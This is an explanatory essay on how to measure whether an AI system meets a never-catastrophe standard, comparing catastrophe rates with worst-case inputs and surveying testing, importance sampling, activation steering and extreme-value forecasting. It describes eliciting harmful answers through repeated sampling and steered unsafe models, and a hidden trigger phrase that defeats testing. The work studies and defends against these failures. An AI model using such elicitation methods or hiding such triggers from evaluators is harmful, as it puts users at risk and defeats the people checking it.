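# Average-case probability and worst-case existence: what a standard of avoiding catastrophe has to measure

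## What are the two quantities, and what does the standard demand?

A catastrophe-only standard requires that an AI system never act catastrophically. It allows ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date or a program that crashes, and forbids only behaviour so bad that it must not happen even once. To check whether a system meets this standard, people can measure two things. The first is the average-case probability of a catastrophe when the inputs follow a fixed pattern, such as the mix of questions that users normally send. The second is the worst case, which is whether any input exists, however unusual, on which the system would act catastrophically.

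The two quantities can differ greatly in a single system. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. Across five agents, the median number of trials needed to see a fall was about 110,000 with random starting poses, but 33 when a program picked the poses that looked most likely to cause a fall.

### A formal model of catastrophe

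Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2016 to call an event a catastrophe if people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, sets a much higher threshold. It counts the destruction of all life on Earth as a catastrophe, and a car hitting a pedestrian as merely undesirable. The mathematics is the same for any threshold, as long as a single catastrophe counts as failure.

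In Christiano's model, an agent goes through a sequence of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers also have an oracle, a procedure that labels any transcript as catastrophic or not. The oracle could be a quality analyst who reads the transcripts. The developers can show it hypothetical transcripts, so labelling can start before the agent has acted. They can no longer consult it once the agent is deployed, because no analyst has time to review each action before the agent takes it. The agent fails outright as soon as it produces a catastrophic transcript in the real world, however much reward it has collected.

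An algorithm gets two scores in this model: its probability of catastrophic failure, and the total reward it collects if it does not fail. The first is an average-case quantity, since it depends on which episodes the world supplies. Christiano also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript no matter what nature does, which an early critic pointed out is a strong assumption. Because this assumption covers every possible input, the model also contains a worst-case quantity.

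His idealised training method also addresses the worst case. Before each episode, the developers search all possible environments for one in which the agent would act catastrophically. If they find one, they add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again, until they find none. For a competent learner, this process converges. But the search is exponentially large, so in practice developers can search only part of the space, and finding no catastrophic behaviour there doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

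"No matter what nature does" covers only plausible observations, meaning those that people have a right to expect the agent to cope with. Christiano wants the oracle to label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent's observations were plausible and it decided very badly.

### The catastrophe rate and the existence claim

Writing both quantities down takes three ingredients. M is the model, which takes an input x and returns an output M(x). C is a catastrophe detector, which returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other; it takes over the job of Christiano's oracle, and real detectors make errors. D is the input distribution, a fixed rule for how likely each input is to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, combine the three into a single number, the catastrophe rate:

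r = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where D supplies the input x.

The existence claim leaves D out:

there is an x such that C(M(x)) = 1.

Its denial, that C(M(x)) = 0 for every x, is the worst-case guarantee.

Engineers who verify neural networks have traditionally asked the worst-case question, which is whether any allowed input makes the network fail. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from a second aircraft. The worst-case question is then whether any input, within stated limits on the two aircraft's positions and speeds, leads the network to a decision that causes a collision. They preferred to estimate the probability of such an input, because finding one doesn't show how bad the network is, and proving that none exists takes too much computation for large networks.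 They also argued that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so a low enough probability is sufficient. A catastrophe-only standard puts that last argument in doubt.

The link between the two quantities is simple arithmetic. When the inputs are discrete, the rate is a sum:

r = the sum, over all x, of D(x) × C(M(x)).

No term in the sum is negative, so if D gives every input some weight, however small, the sum is zero exactly when C(M(x)) is zero for every x. A rate of zero is then equivalent to there being no catastrophic input, which is why Webb and colleagues identify a probability of exactly zero with a formally verifiable network.

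The condition that D must give every possible input positive probability is easy to overlook. Wu and Hilton ran their experiments on eight artificial distributions, one of which produces only hexadecimal characters, and a rate of zero under that distribution would leave every English sentence unexamined. When inputs are continuous, a single point has zero probability even under a distribution that covers the whole space. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, therefore distinguish the supremum of a loss, its true worst value, from the essential supremum, which ignores any set of inputs that has zero probability. Text is discrete and language models accept inputs only up to a maximum length, so a uniform distribution over all their inputs meets the condition. As the Alignment Research Center observes, that distribution must include any catastrophic inputs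 that exist, although they may look like nothing a user would ever type.

A rate above zero doesn't show who can find a catastrophic input. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), the size in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and that exactly one prompt of twenty tokens makes it act catastrophically. Under a uniform distribution over twenty-token prompts, the rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴. Random testing would almost certainly never find the prompt, but someone who knows it could type it in seconds. How hard the prompt is to find depends on factors that aren't in the formula, such as whether similar prompts produce warning signs.

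An experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, gives a less artificial case. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a classifier meant to catch sentences that continued a story by describing an injury to a character. A missed sentence was a deliberately mild stand-in for a catastrophe. The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages in ordinary test data, both before and after the researchers retrained it on examples that people had written to defeat it. But after the retraining, contractors with a search tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13. Two misses are too few to reveal a modest change in the rate, but someone who looked only at the ordinary test data would have concluded that the retraining had done nothing.

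### Why the existence claim needs a threshold

In the definitions above, M returns one fixed output for each input. Wu and Hilton arranged this by always taking the model's likeliest next token, a setting known as temperature 0 or greedy decoding. Chat assistants usually sample instead: the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one at random in line with those probabilities, and the process repeats. The same prompt can then give a safe answer on Monday and a catastrophic one on Tuesday. Each input has its own per-input probability,

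q(x) = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x held fixed and the chance coming from the sampling,

and the catastrophe rate is the average of q(x) over D. The function has several names. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query risk. Uesato and colleagues had used the same function for their humanoid, and they pointed out that an adversary who knew it would simply test the input with the highest q again and again.

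Sampling makes the plain existence claim true almost by default. The softmax, the usual formula for turning a model's internal scores into probabilities, never gives exactly zero, so every sequence of tokens, including the catastrophic ones, has some positive probability after every prompt. Truncation is the exception. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes methods such as top-k sampling, which keeps the k most likely words at each step and sets the probabilities of all the others to zero. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) notes, because it keeps only one token. Truncation rules out some catastrophic outputs after some prompts, but the existence claim remains true unless truncation rules out all of them after all prompts.

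Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repeated sampling by giving five openly available models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no trick wording. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.6% to 63.9%, and Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge decided what was harmful, the models are small, and the harms fall well short of catastrophe. But the claim "no answer to this request is ever harmful" is clearly false for many requests that a model refuses nearly every time.

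Other positive probabilities are too small to matter. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a study of when people can get a model to reproduce its training text, gives the example of a sequence that the model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of producing on each attempt. Producing it at least once with 95% probability would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or roughly eight billion years at a billion attempts a day.

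The existence claim therefore needs a minimum per-input probability, τ. An input x is catastrophic if q(x) ≥ τ, and the existence claim becomes that at least one such input exists. Nothing in the model determines τ, so somebody has to choose it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) similarly defines extraction of training text by a number of queries and a minimum probability of success across all of them, and suggests choosing these values based on the computing power an adversary can be expected to have. For catastrophes, if an attacker can send one prompt a million times and the developer will accept at most a 1% chance that any of the answers is catastrophic, then τ is about 10⁻⁸.

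A threshold stops the existence claim from being trivially true, but the claim may still be true. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within a particular theoretical framework, that if a model has any non-zero probability of showing a behaviour, there are prompts that trigger it, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. To the extent that real models fit the framework, a tiny q on one prompt does not show that q is small on other prompts.

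The threshold also weakens the link between the two quantities. If no catastrophic input exists, then q(x) is below τ everywhere, so the catastrophe rate under every distribution is below τ, rather than zero as in the version without a threshold. A positive rate no longer implies that a catastrophic input exists, because inputs below the threshold can account for all of it. Taking the worst result from a sample does not reliably show whether a catastrophic input exists. Jones and colleagues forecast worst-query risk, the highest q among n prompts drawn from a given distribution. This maximum covers only the sampled prompts, which would almost certainly not include the single bad prompt in the twenty-token example.

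### What "never" refers to

Neither quantity measures exactly what the standard demands. The Alignment Research Center defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world, and whether it occurs depends on which inputs the system receives over its whole life. A catastrophic input that nobody ever sends causes no catastrophe. A low rate of catastrophic behaviour under D may not be enough, however. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that heavy use can turn an improbable event into an eventual certainty, and that distribution shift, including deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards, can make rare failures much more common.

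The usual compromises between average and worst case allow failures on rare inputs, which are the ones that matter under a catastrophe-only standard. Robey and colleagues, for example, train image classifiers to withstand most small changes to an image but let them fail on a small fraction, arguing that a few rare cases cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case training. That trade is reasonable when a failure means a mislabelled picture.

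Suppose an assistant answers one billion queries a day and has a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹² under ordinary use. The rate is invented, but the volume is realistic, since Jones et al. and Angell et al. both write of billions of queries a day. Two very different systems fit this description. Every query might carry the same one-in-a-trillion chance of a catastrophic answer, or one query in a trillion might contain a phrase that always produces a catastrophic answer, while all other queries are harmless. With τ at 10⁻⁸, the existence claim is false for the first system and true for the second, and a developer who knows only the rate cannot tell which system is deployed. Does this assistant meet a standard under which no catastrophe may happen even once, and does the answer change if some users are trying to cause one?

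## How low must the probability be when nobody chooses the inputs?

An average-case measure is most likely to support the standard when nobody is trying to cause a catastrophe. Users send their usual queries, the developer tests the system on the same mix of inputs, D, and each query is drawn independently from D. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from one distribution, which lets them isolate the effect of scale. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, far fewer than a deployed model answers in a day. Even under these conditions, meeting the standard requires a catastrophe rate far lower than anyone can confirm by running tests and counting failures.

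### From one query to a year of queries

If the catastrophe rate is r, a single query passes without a catastrophe with probability 1 − r. For independent queries these probabilities multiply, so n queries all pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−rn) when r is small.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) derived the same formula for aircraft or reactor control programs, which may process 10 to 100 inputs a second.

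The assistant in the earlier example answers a billion queries a day with a rate of 10⁻¹². The chance of at least one catastrophe on any single day is less than 0.1%. Over a year, n is 3.65 × 10¹¹ and rn is 0.365, so the chance rises to about 31%. It passes 50% after about 1.9 years and reaches 97% after ten.

The product rn is the expected number of catastrophes, which is close to the probability of at least one only when rn is small. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The average is one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

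The formula depends only on r and n. An assistant that carries the same tiny risk on every query and an assistant with one phrase that triggers a catastrophe both have a 31% chance of a catastrophe in the year, provided that users send the phrase as often as D predicts. As long as nobody chooses the inputs, a developer who knows the rate doesn't need to know which of the two assistants is deployed.

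Real queries are not quite independent. A prompt that spreads on social media may arrive thousands of times in a week, and if it is dangerous, the catastrophes will cluster. Clustering makes a year with no catastrophe more likely at the same average rate. However the queries depend on one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed rn, which for this assistant is 36.5%. So the independence assumption matters little for predicting the outcome from a known rate, but it matters more for inferring the rate from tests.

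### Turning "never" into a number

Any positive rate leaves some chance of a catastrophe. A developer applying the standard through the rate must therefore choose a tolerated chance, δ, over a stated period. When δ is small, the highest acceptable rate is about δ/n, where n is the number of queries in that period. At a billion queries a day, a tolerance of 1% a year requires a rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, roughly 36 times lower than the assistant's.

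There is a good case that this abandons the standard, since a rule that tolerates a 1% chance per year permits the event that the standard forbids. The chance accumulates to 26% over thirty years and 63% over a hundred, and ten such systems would together have almost a 10% chance in a single year. The acceptable rate also falls as traffic grows, so a model that meets the requirement today can fail it next year. And the word "never" gives no reason to choose 1% rather than 0.1%. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier work on critical software, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) treated the choice to accept a less stringent requirement as a socio-political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence can't settle.

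The opposite answer starts from the fact that finite evidence always leaves some doubt. Anyone who applies an absolute standard has to decide how much doubt to accept, and a number makes that decision explicit. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between evidence that a program is free of faults and evidence that its failure rate is below some bound, and the 1% can be read in either way. It could be a frequency, meaning that the system is capable of catastrophe and will cause at least one in one year out of a hundred. Or it could be a degree of doubt, meaning that the claim is still "never" and the developer is 99% confident that the system is incapable of catastrophe. This doubt doesn't accumulate, since a faultless system is still faultless after a century of use, so the overall chance of a catastrophe stays at or below 1% however long the system runs.

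The standard survives only if the 1% is read as doubt about whether the model is capable of catastrophe. That reading fits language models badly, because nearly any model that samples its answers is, strictly speaking, capable of it. Replacing the claim of incapability with a threshold on the per-input probability doesn't help unless the threshold is very low. A guarantee that no input reaches the 10⁻⁸ used earlier would still allow an average rate just under 10⁻⁸, or nearly ten catastrophes a day at this volume. For the guarantee alone to keep the risk within the 1% tolerance, the threshold would also have to be about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. A developer who adopts the 1% figure for such a model is accepting a nonzero rate of catastrophe, which may be sensible but is not the same as promising that one will never happen.

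### How many tests would confirm the rate?

Suppose a developer runs N tests on independent draws from D and sees no catastrophe. If the true rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)ᴺ, or about e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. N tests without a failure therefore give a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three.

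As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence here means that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. To say that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, the developer would also need some belief about the rate before the tests began.

A thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.3%, which at a billion queries a day is compatible with three million catastrophes a day. To lower the bound to 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, the developer would need about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ clean tests, or some 300 years of the assistant's traffic. In general, a deployment of n queries with tolerance δ needs about 3n/δ clean tests, regardless of how fast the computers are.

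| Tolerated chance of a catastrophe per year | Highest acceptable rate | Clean tests needed | Equivalent in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 28 years |
| 1% | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 300 years |
| 0.1% | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3,000 years |
| One in a million | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3 million years |

The tests need fresh inputs as well as a lot of computing, and users will not have written 300 years' worth of queries. Sampling many answers to each existing query is a poor substitute. It could reveal a small risk spread evenly over all queries, but it would miss a fatal phrase that none of the existing queries contains.

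The answers then need labels. If an automated catastrophe detector raises one false alarm per billion harmless answers, people will have about 110,000 transcripts to review. If it misses half of all catastrophes, the upper bound doubles. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and that this had made doubts about the test equipment and the procedure that judges each result more important.

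Direct testing becomes difficult at much higher failure rates than these. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues calculated that their simulated humanoid would need more than 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more than the number of episodes used to train it. They also used random tests to try to pick the most reliable of 50 versions saved during training, but 36 never fell, so they had no basis for ranking those 36. The humanoid's failure rate of one in 110,000 is more than 300 million times higher than the rate the assistant would need.

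### The argument from safety-critical software

Reliability engineers had reached the same conclusion about ordinary software decades earlier. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discussed the requirement that a civil airliner have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Because an aircraft also contains many critical systems, they thought the requirement reasonable. An assistant with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would have a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe over the same 30 years.

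Their analysis is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as test results come in. For an observer who begins with no belief at all, they derived a simple formula. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running cleanly for 1,000 more. An observer who wants even odds of 10⁹ hours without a failure needs 10⁹ clean hours first, about 114,000 years. By the same formula, the assistant needs 99 years of clean traffic for a 99% chance that the next year will be clean. The rule of three gave 300 years because it puts a 95% upper bound on the failure rate instead of predicting the coming year. Littlewood and Strigini expected the two approaches to agree within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong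 beliefs.

In the 1993 journal version of their argument, Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A developer can run many more copies of a language model than of a flight computer, so testing would take less time, but it would require the same number of tests.

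A developer who fixes each fault as testing reveals it makes slower and slower progress, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that the developers would have to remove 17 faults to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Finding the last of them would take an average of 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal operating speed.

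Redundancy helps less than it would if separately written programs failed independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions vote on every output. If the failures were independent, the system would fail about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence in the 1980s by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

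The same caution applies to an AI model with a safety filter. A model with a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁸ and a filter that misses one catastrophic answer in a million would together reach 10⁻¹⁴, but only if the filter is no worse on the model's actual failures than it was on the examples used to measure it. To confirm the combined rate directly, the developer would have to test the model and filter together, which would take the original number of tests.

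Regulators excluded software faults from the airliner requirement of 10⁻⁹. The guidance for certifying flight software prescribed good development practice instead of a failure probability, because no available method could support such a number with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice falls far short of showing that software meets a requirement like 10⁻⁹. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on a single program being extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time, for instance, never assumed a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, a policy that leads back to separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

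### How much can prior evidence help?

All these testing requirements assume that the developer knows little about the system before the tests begin, but some evidence is usually available. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists successful operation in other settings, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process. Such evidence can justify some initial confidence, which reduces the number of tests needed.

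Stating that confidence honestly is difficult. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, and few assessors could defend one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion given the test results.

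Salako and Muhammad's formula for the case in which no test fails can be applied to the assistant. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the assistant's rate is at most 10⁻¹⁶, and has no opinion about how high it might be otherwise. The worst-case chance of a catastrophe in the coming year then falls to 1% after about 1.2 × 10¹² clean tests, or 3.4 years of traffic. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 27 years. Both periods are much shorter than 99 or 300 years. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that relatively high initial confidence in a self-driving vehicle could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

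With 99% initial confidence, the assessor needs almost no tests, so nearly all the assurance comes from the initial belief. A good record with earlier products might justify that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the next attempt's probability of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would justify about 92%. But a success here means a product that actually achieved the extreme reliability in question, and the developer would have had to establish that for each of the ten.

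Machine learning makes strong initial confidence harder to defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) contrasts protection software, which may be free of faults, with autonomous vehicle software, which nobody can expect to be fault-free because it relies on imperfect learned components. Language models are also learned, and a careful training process is weak evidence for a rate of 10⁻¹⁶ when nobody has confirmed such a rate in any earlier model.

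The inference also depends on the quality of the test data. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) report earlier findings that small departures from independence between tests can change the conclusions significantly. They also examined records that show when a vehicle's safety monitor failed but not whether the failure was a missed hazard or a false alarm. Even assessors who used such records cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

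Conservative Bayesian inference can therefore reduce the number of tests by a factor of ten or a hundred, if the assessor has good reason to be confident in a rate that nobody has observed. A developer without such a reason has to learn more from each test than whether the model passed, for instance by measuring how likely a catastrophic answer was on a query the model answered safely.

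## Can a probability too small to sample be estimated?

Without any sampling, a developer can calculate the exact probability that a language model gives one particular answer to one particular prompt, even if it is 10⁻³⁰. The developer runs the model once over the prompt and answer together and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. But the catastrophe rate depends on every prompt that users might send and every form a catastrophic answer might take, and there are too many combinations to add up.

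Researchers have tried three ways to estimate probabilities too small to sample. Some sample from a different distribution, where failures are common, then correct for the difference. Others measure how the risk rises among the worst ordinary prompts and extend the trend. The Alignment Research Center hopes to calculate the rate from the model's internal structure. All three have had some success on probabilities that researchers could also check by brute force, but each relies on an assumption that gets harder to check as the rate falls.

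### Sampling where the failures are

The method of sampling from a different distribution is called importance sampling. It starts from the formula for the catastrophe rate:

r = the sum, over all x, of D(x) × C(M(x)).

The developer picks a second distribution, Q, which must give positive probability to every catastrophic input that D can supply. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

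r = the sum, over all x, of Q(x) × [D(x)/Q(x)] × C(M(x)).

The right-hand side is now an average over inputs from Q, so the developer can draw inputs from Q instead of D, as long as each catastrophe counts as D(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. This fraction, the density ratio, is how many times more likely the input is under D than under Q.

Suppose one prompt in a billion contains a phrase that always causes a catastrophe. A developer who suspects the phrase chooses a Q that puts it into one prompt in ten. The density ratio for those prompts is 10⁻⁹ divided by 0.1, or 10⁻⁸. Out of 1,000 prompts from Q, about 100 cause a catastrophe. Each counts as 10⁻⁸, so the average over all 1,000 is about 10⁻⁹, with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 10¹¹ prompts to get the same error.

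This works because the developer already suspected the phrase. Suppose a second phrase, ten times as common in real use, is just as dangerous, and Q leaves it at roughly its natural frequency of one in 100 million. The true rate is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, but almost every run of 1,000 prompts will still give about 10⁻⁹. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning right on average over many runs, because about one run in 100,000 includes the second phrase and comes out far too high. But a developer who does a single run will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low, and the calculated margin of error won't show this because it comes from the same prompts.

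The ideal Q would produce only catastrophic inputs, in proportion to how often each occurs under D. Constructing it would require knowing every catastrophic input, so researchers search for an approximation.

Wu and Hilton tested two such searches on small language models with one, two and four layers. A rare token stood in for a catastrophe, and they wanted to estimate how often the model would rank it as the most likely next token on prompts from one of their artificial distributions. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, established using about four billion random prompts, and then limited each method to about 65,000 (2¹⁶) runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would usually return zero, because even a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would appear less than once on average.

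Wu and Hilton tested two methods that search for prompts likely to produce a target token. One adjusts each position in the prompt separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts with higher scores. They compared both with activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to the values inside the model just before the output, and calculates how often the model would output the target under that distribution. One version splits each set of internal values into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine the first part from any prompt with the second part from any other, so 65,000 prompts supply about four billion combinations.

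Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. However, Wu and Hilton scored each method after adjusting its estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a developer who needs to confirm a rate of 10⁻¹⁴ has no known probabilities that small for fitting the curve.

The searches also need some sign that a prompt is getting closer to causing a failure. Wu and Hilton describe a case with no such sign, based on SHA-256, a function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the first 40 bits for a prompt match a stored pattern. The best known way to find such a prompt is trial and error, which would take about a trillion attempts. But someone who noticed the comparison in the model's weights could estimate the probability as 2⁻⁴⁰, or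 about 10⁻¹², without finding such a prompt. Estimating from the model's internals is attractive for this reason, although importance sampling has done better in tests so far.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to answers instead of prompts. They wanted the per-input probability, q(x), of a harmful answer to one fixed request, and in place of Q they used an unsafe version of the same model. They made this version with a technique called activation steering. They recorded the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the averages, and added that difference to the activations while the model was writing. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

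A model steered too strongly writes answers that the original model would almost never give, which makes the estimate erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models' token probabilities and switched to the original model after the first part of each answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point.

On the 313 requests from the repeated-sampling experiment, the result matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. The same reduction would shorten the 300 years of testing for the assistant in the earlier example to between 15 and 30 years, although the reduction tends to grow as harmful answers get rarer.

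The main comparison left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer. It therefore tested the method mostly on probabilities above about 10⁻⁴, but some of the published estimates are far smaller. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by brute-force sampling. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request was exactly zero, which can't be the true value for a model that samples from its full range of tokens. The most likely explanation is that the judge found nothing harmful among the answers from the unsafe version. The method also requires access to the model's weights. Harmless rewordings moved the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

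### Extending the trend from ordinary prompts

Jones and colleagues use the per-input probabilities of a modest number of test prompts to estimate how bad the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard distributions, however the ordinary values are distributed. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

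They first convert each probability q into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln q),

which rises as q rises. If S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ, then a Gumbel pattern makes the logarithm of S nearly a straight line for high scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

By definition, only one prompt in n scores above the one-in-n prompt, so S is 1/n there. Solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

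The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to the deployment's value of n, the number of prompts. On this line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln q by the same factor.

Suppose, for example, that the one-in-100 prompt has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer and the one-in-1,000 prompt has a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so extrapolating to the one-in-10,000 prompt gives 4.5. The last column below repeats the calculation with a slightly lower measurement for the one-in-1,000 prompt, 10⁻⁶·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶.

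| Prompt | Chance of a harmful answer, if the one-in-1,000 prompt has 10⁻⁶ | The same, if it has 10⁻⁶·⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One in 100,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One in a million | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One in a billion | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The forecasts for a given prompt stay within about a factor of ten of each other, but the estimates of how many prompts produce a harmful answer at least half the time differ far more. The first measurement gives about one in 2.5 × 10¹³, or one about every 70 years at a billion queries a day. The second gives about one in 6 × 10¹⁷, or one every 1.7 million years. A small error in the slope therefore hardly affects the forecast for the worst prompt of the day but can make the forecast for these dangerous prompts meaningless.

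To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they could calculate q directly, because it was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of harmful instructions. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest q among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

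Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the straight-line forecasts came within a factor of ten, and 34% were underestimates, the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts instead of a line to the worst ones, underestimated 72% of the time. The straight-line forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average, although most of the probabilities involved were small.

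A fixed sentence is a convenient but narrow target, because the same instructions can be worded in many other ways. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that counted any answer containing a substance-specific keyword. Many, but not all, of the tails still looked roughly straight. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. From 30% of a set of 7,725 requests, they accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%, but that group was only a little more than twice as large.

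Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that people who try to misuse the model don't adapt their prompts to its responses. Extrapolating the straight line also requires the worst prompts in deployment to be more extreme members of the same family as the worst prompts in testing. An assistant with one fatal phrase breaks this requirement even if nobody is looking for the phrase. Prompts without the phrase would all have low scores that fit a straight line, and the line would contain no information about the phrase. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude, while the assistant's yearly traffic of 3.65 × 10¹¹ queries is more than eight orders of magnitude larger than a test set of 1,000.

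### Calculating the rate from the model's structure

Both methods above start from examples of the model's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how knowing a network's structure could replace most of those examples. Suppose the catastrophe detector flags an answer only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one answer in a million. If the structure of the model, the detector and the input distribution implies that the conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply to give a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes roughly three million samples, whereas observing all three together would take roughly 10¹⁸.

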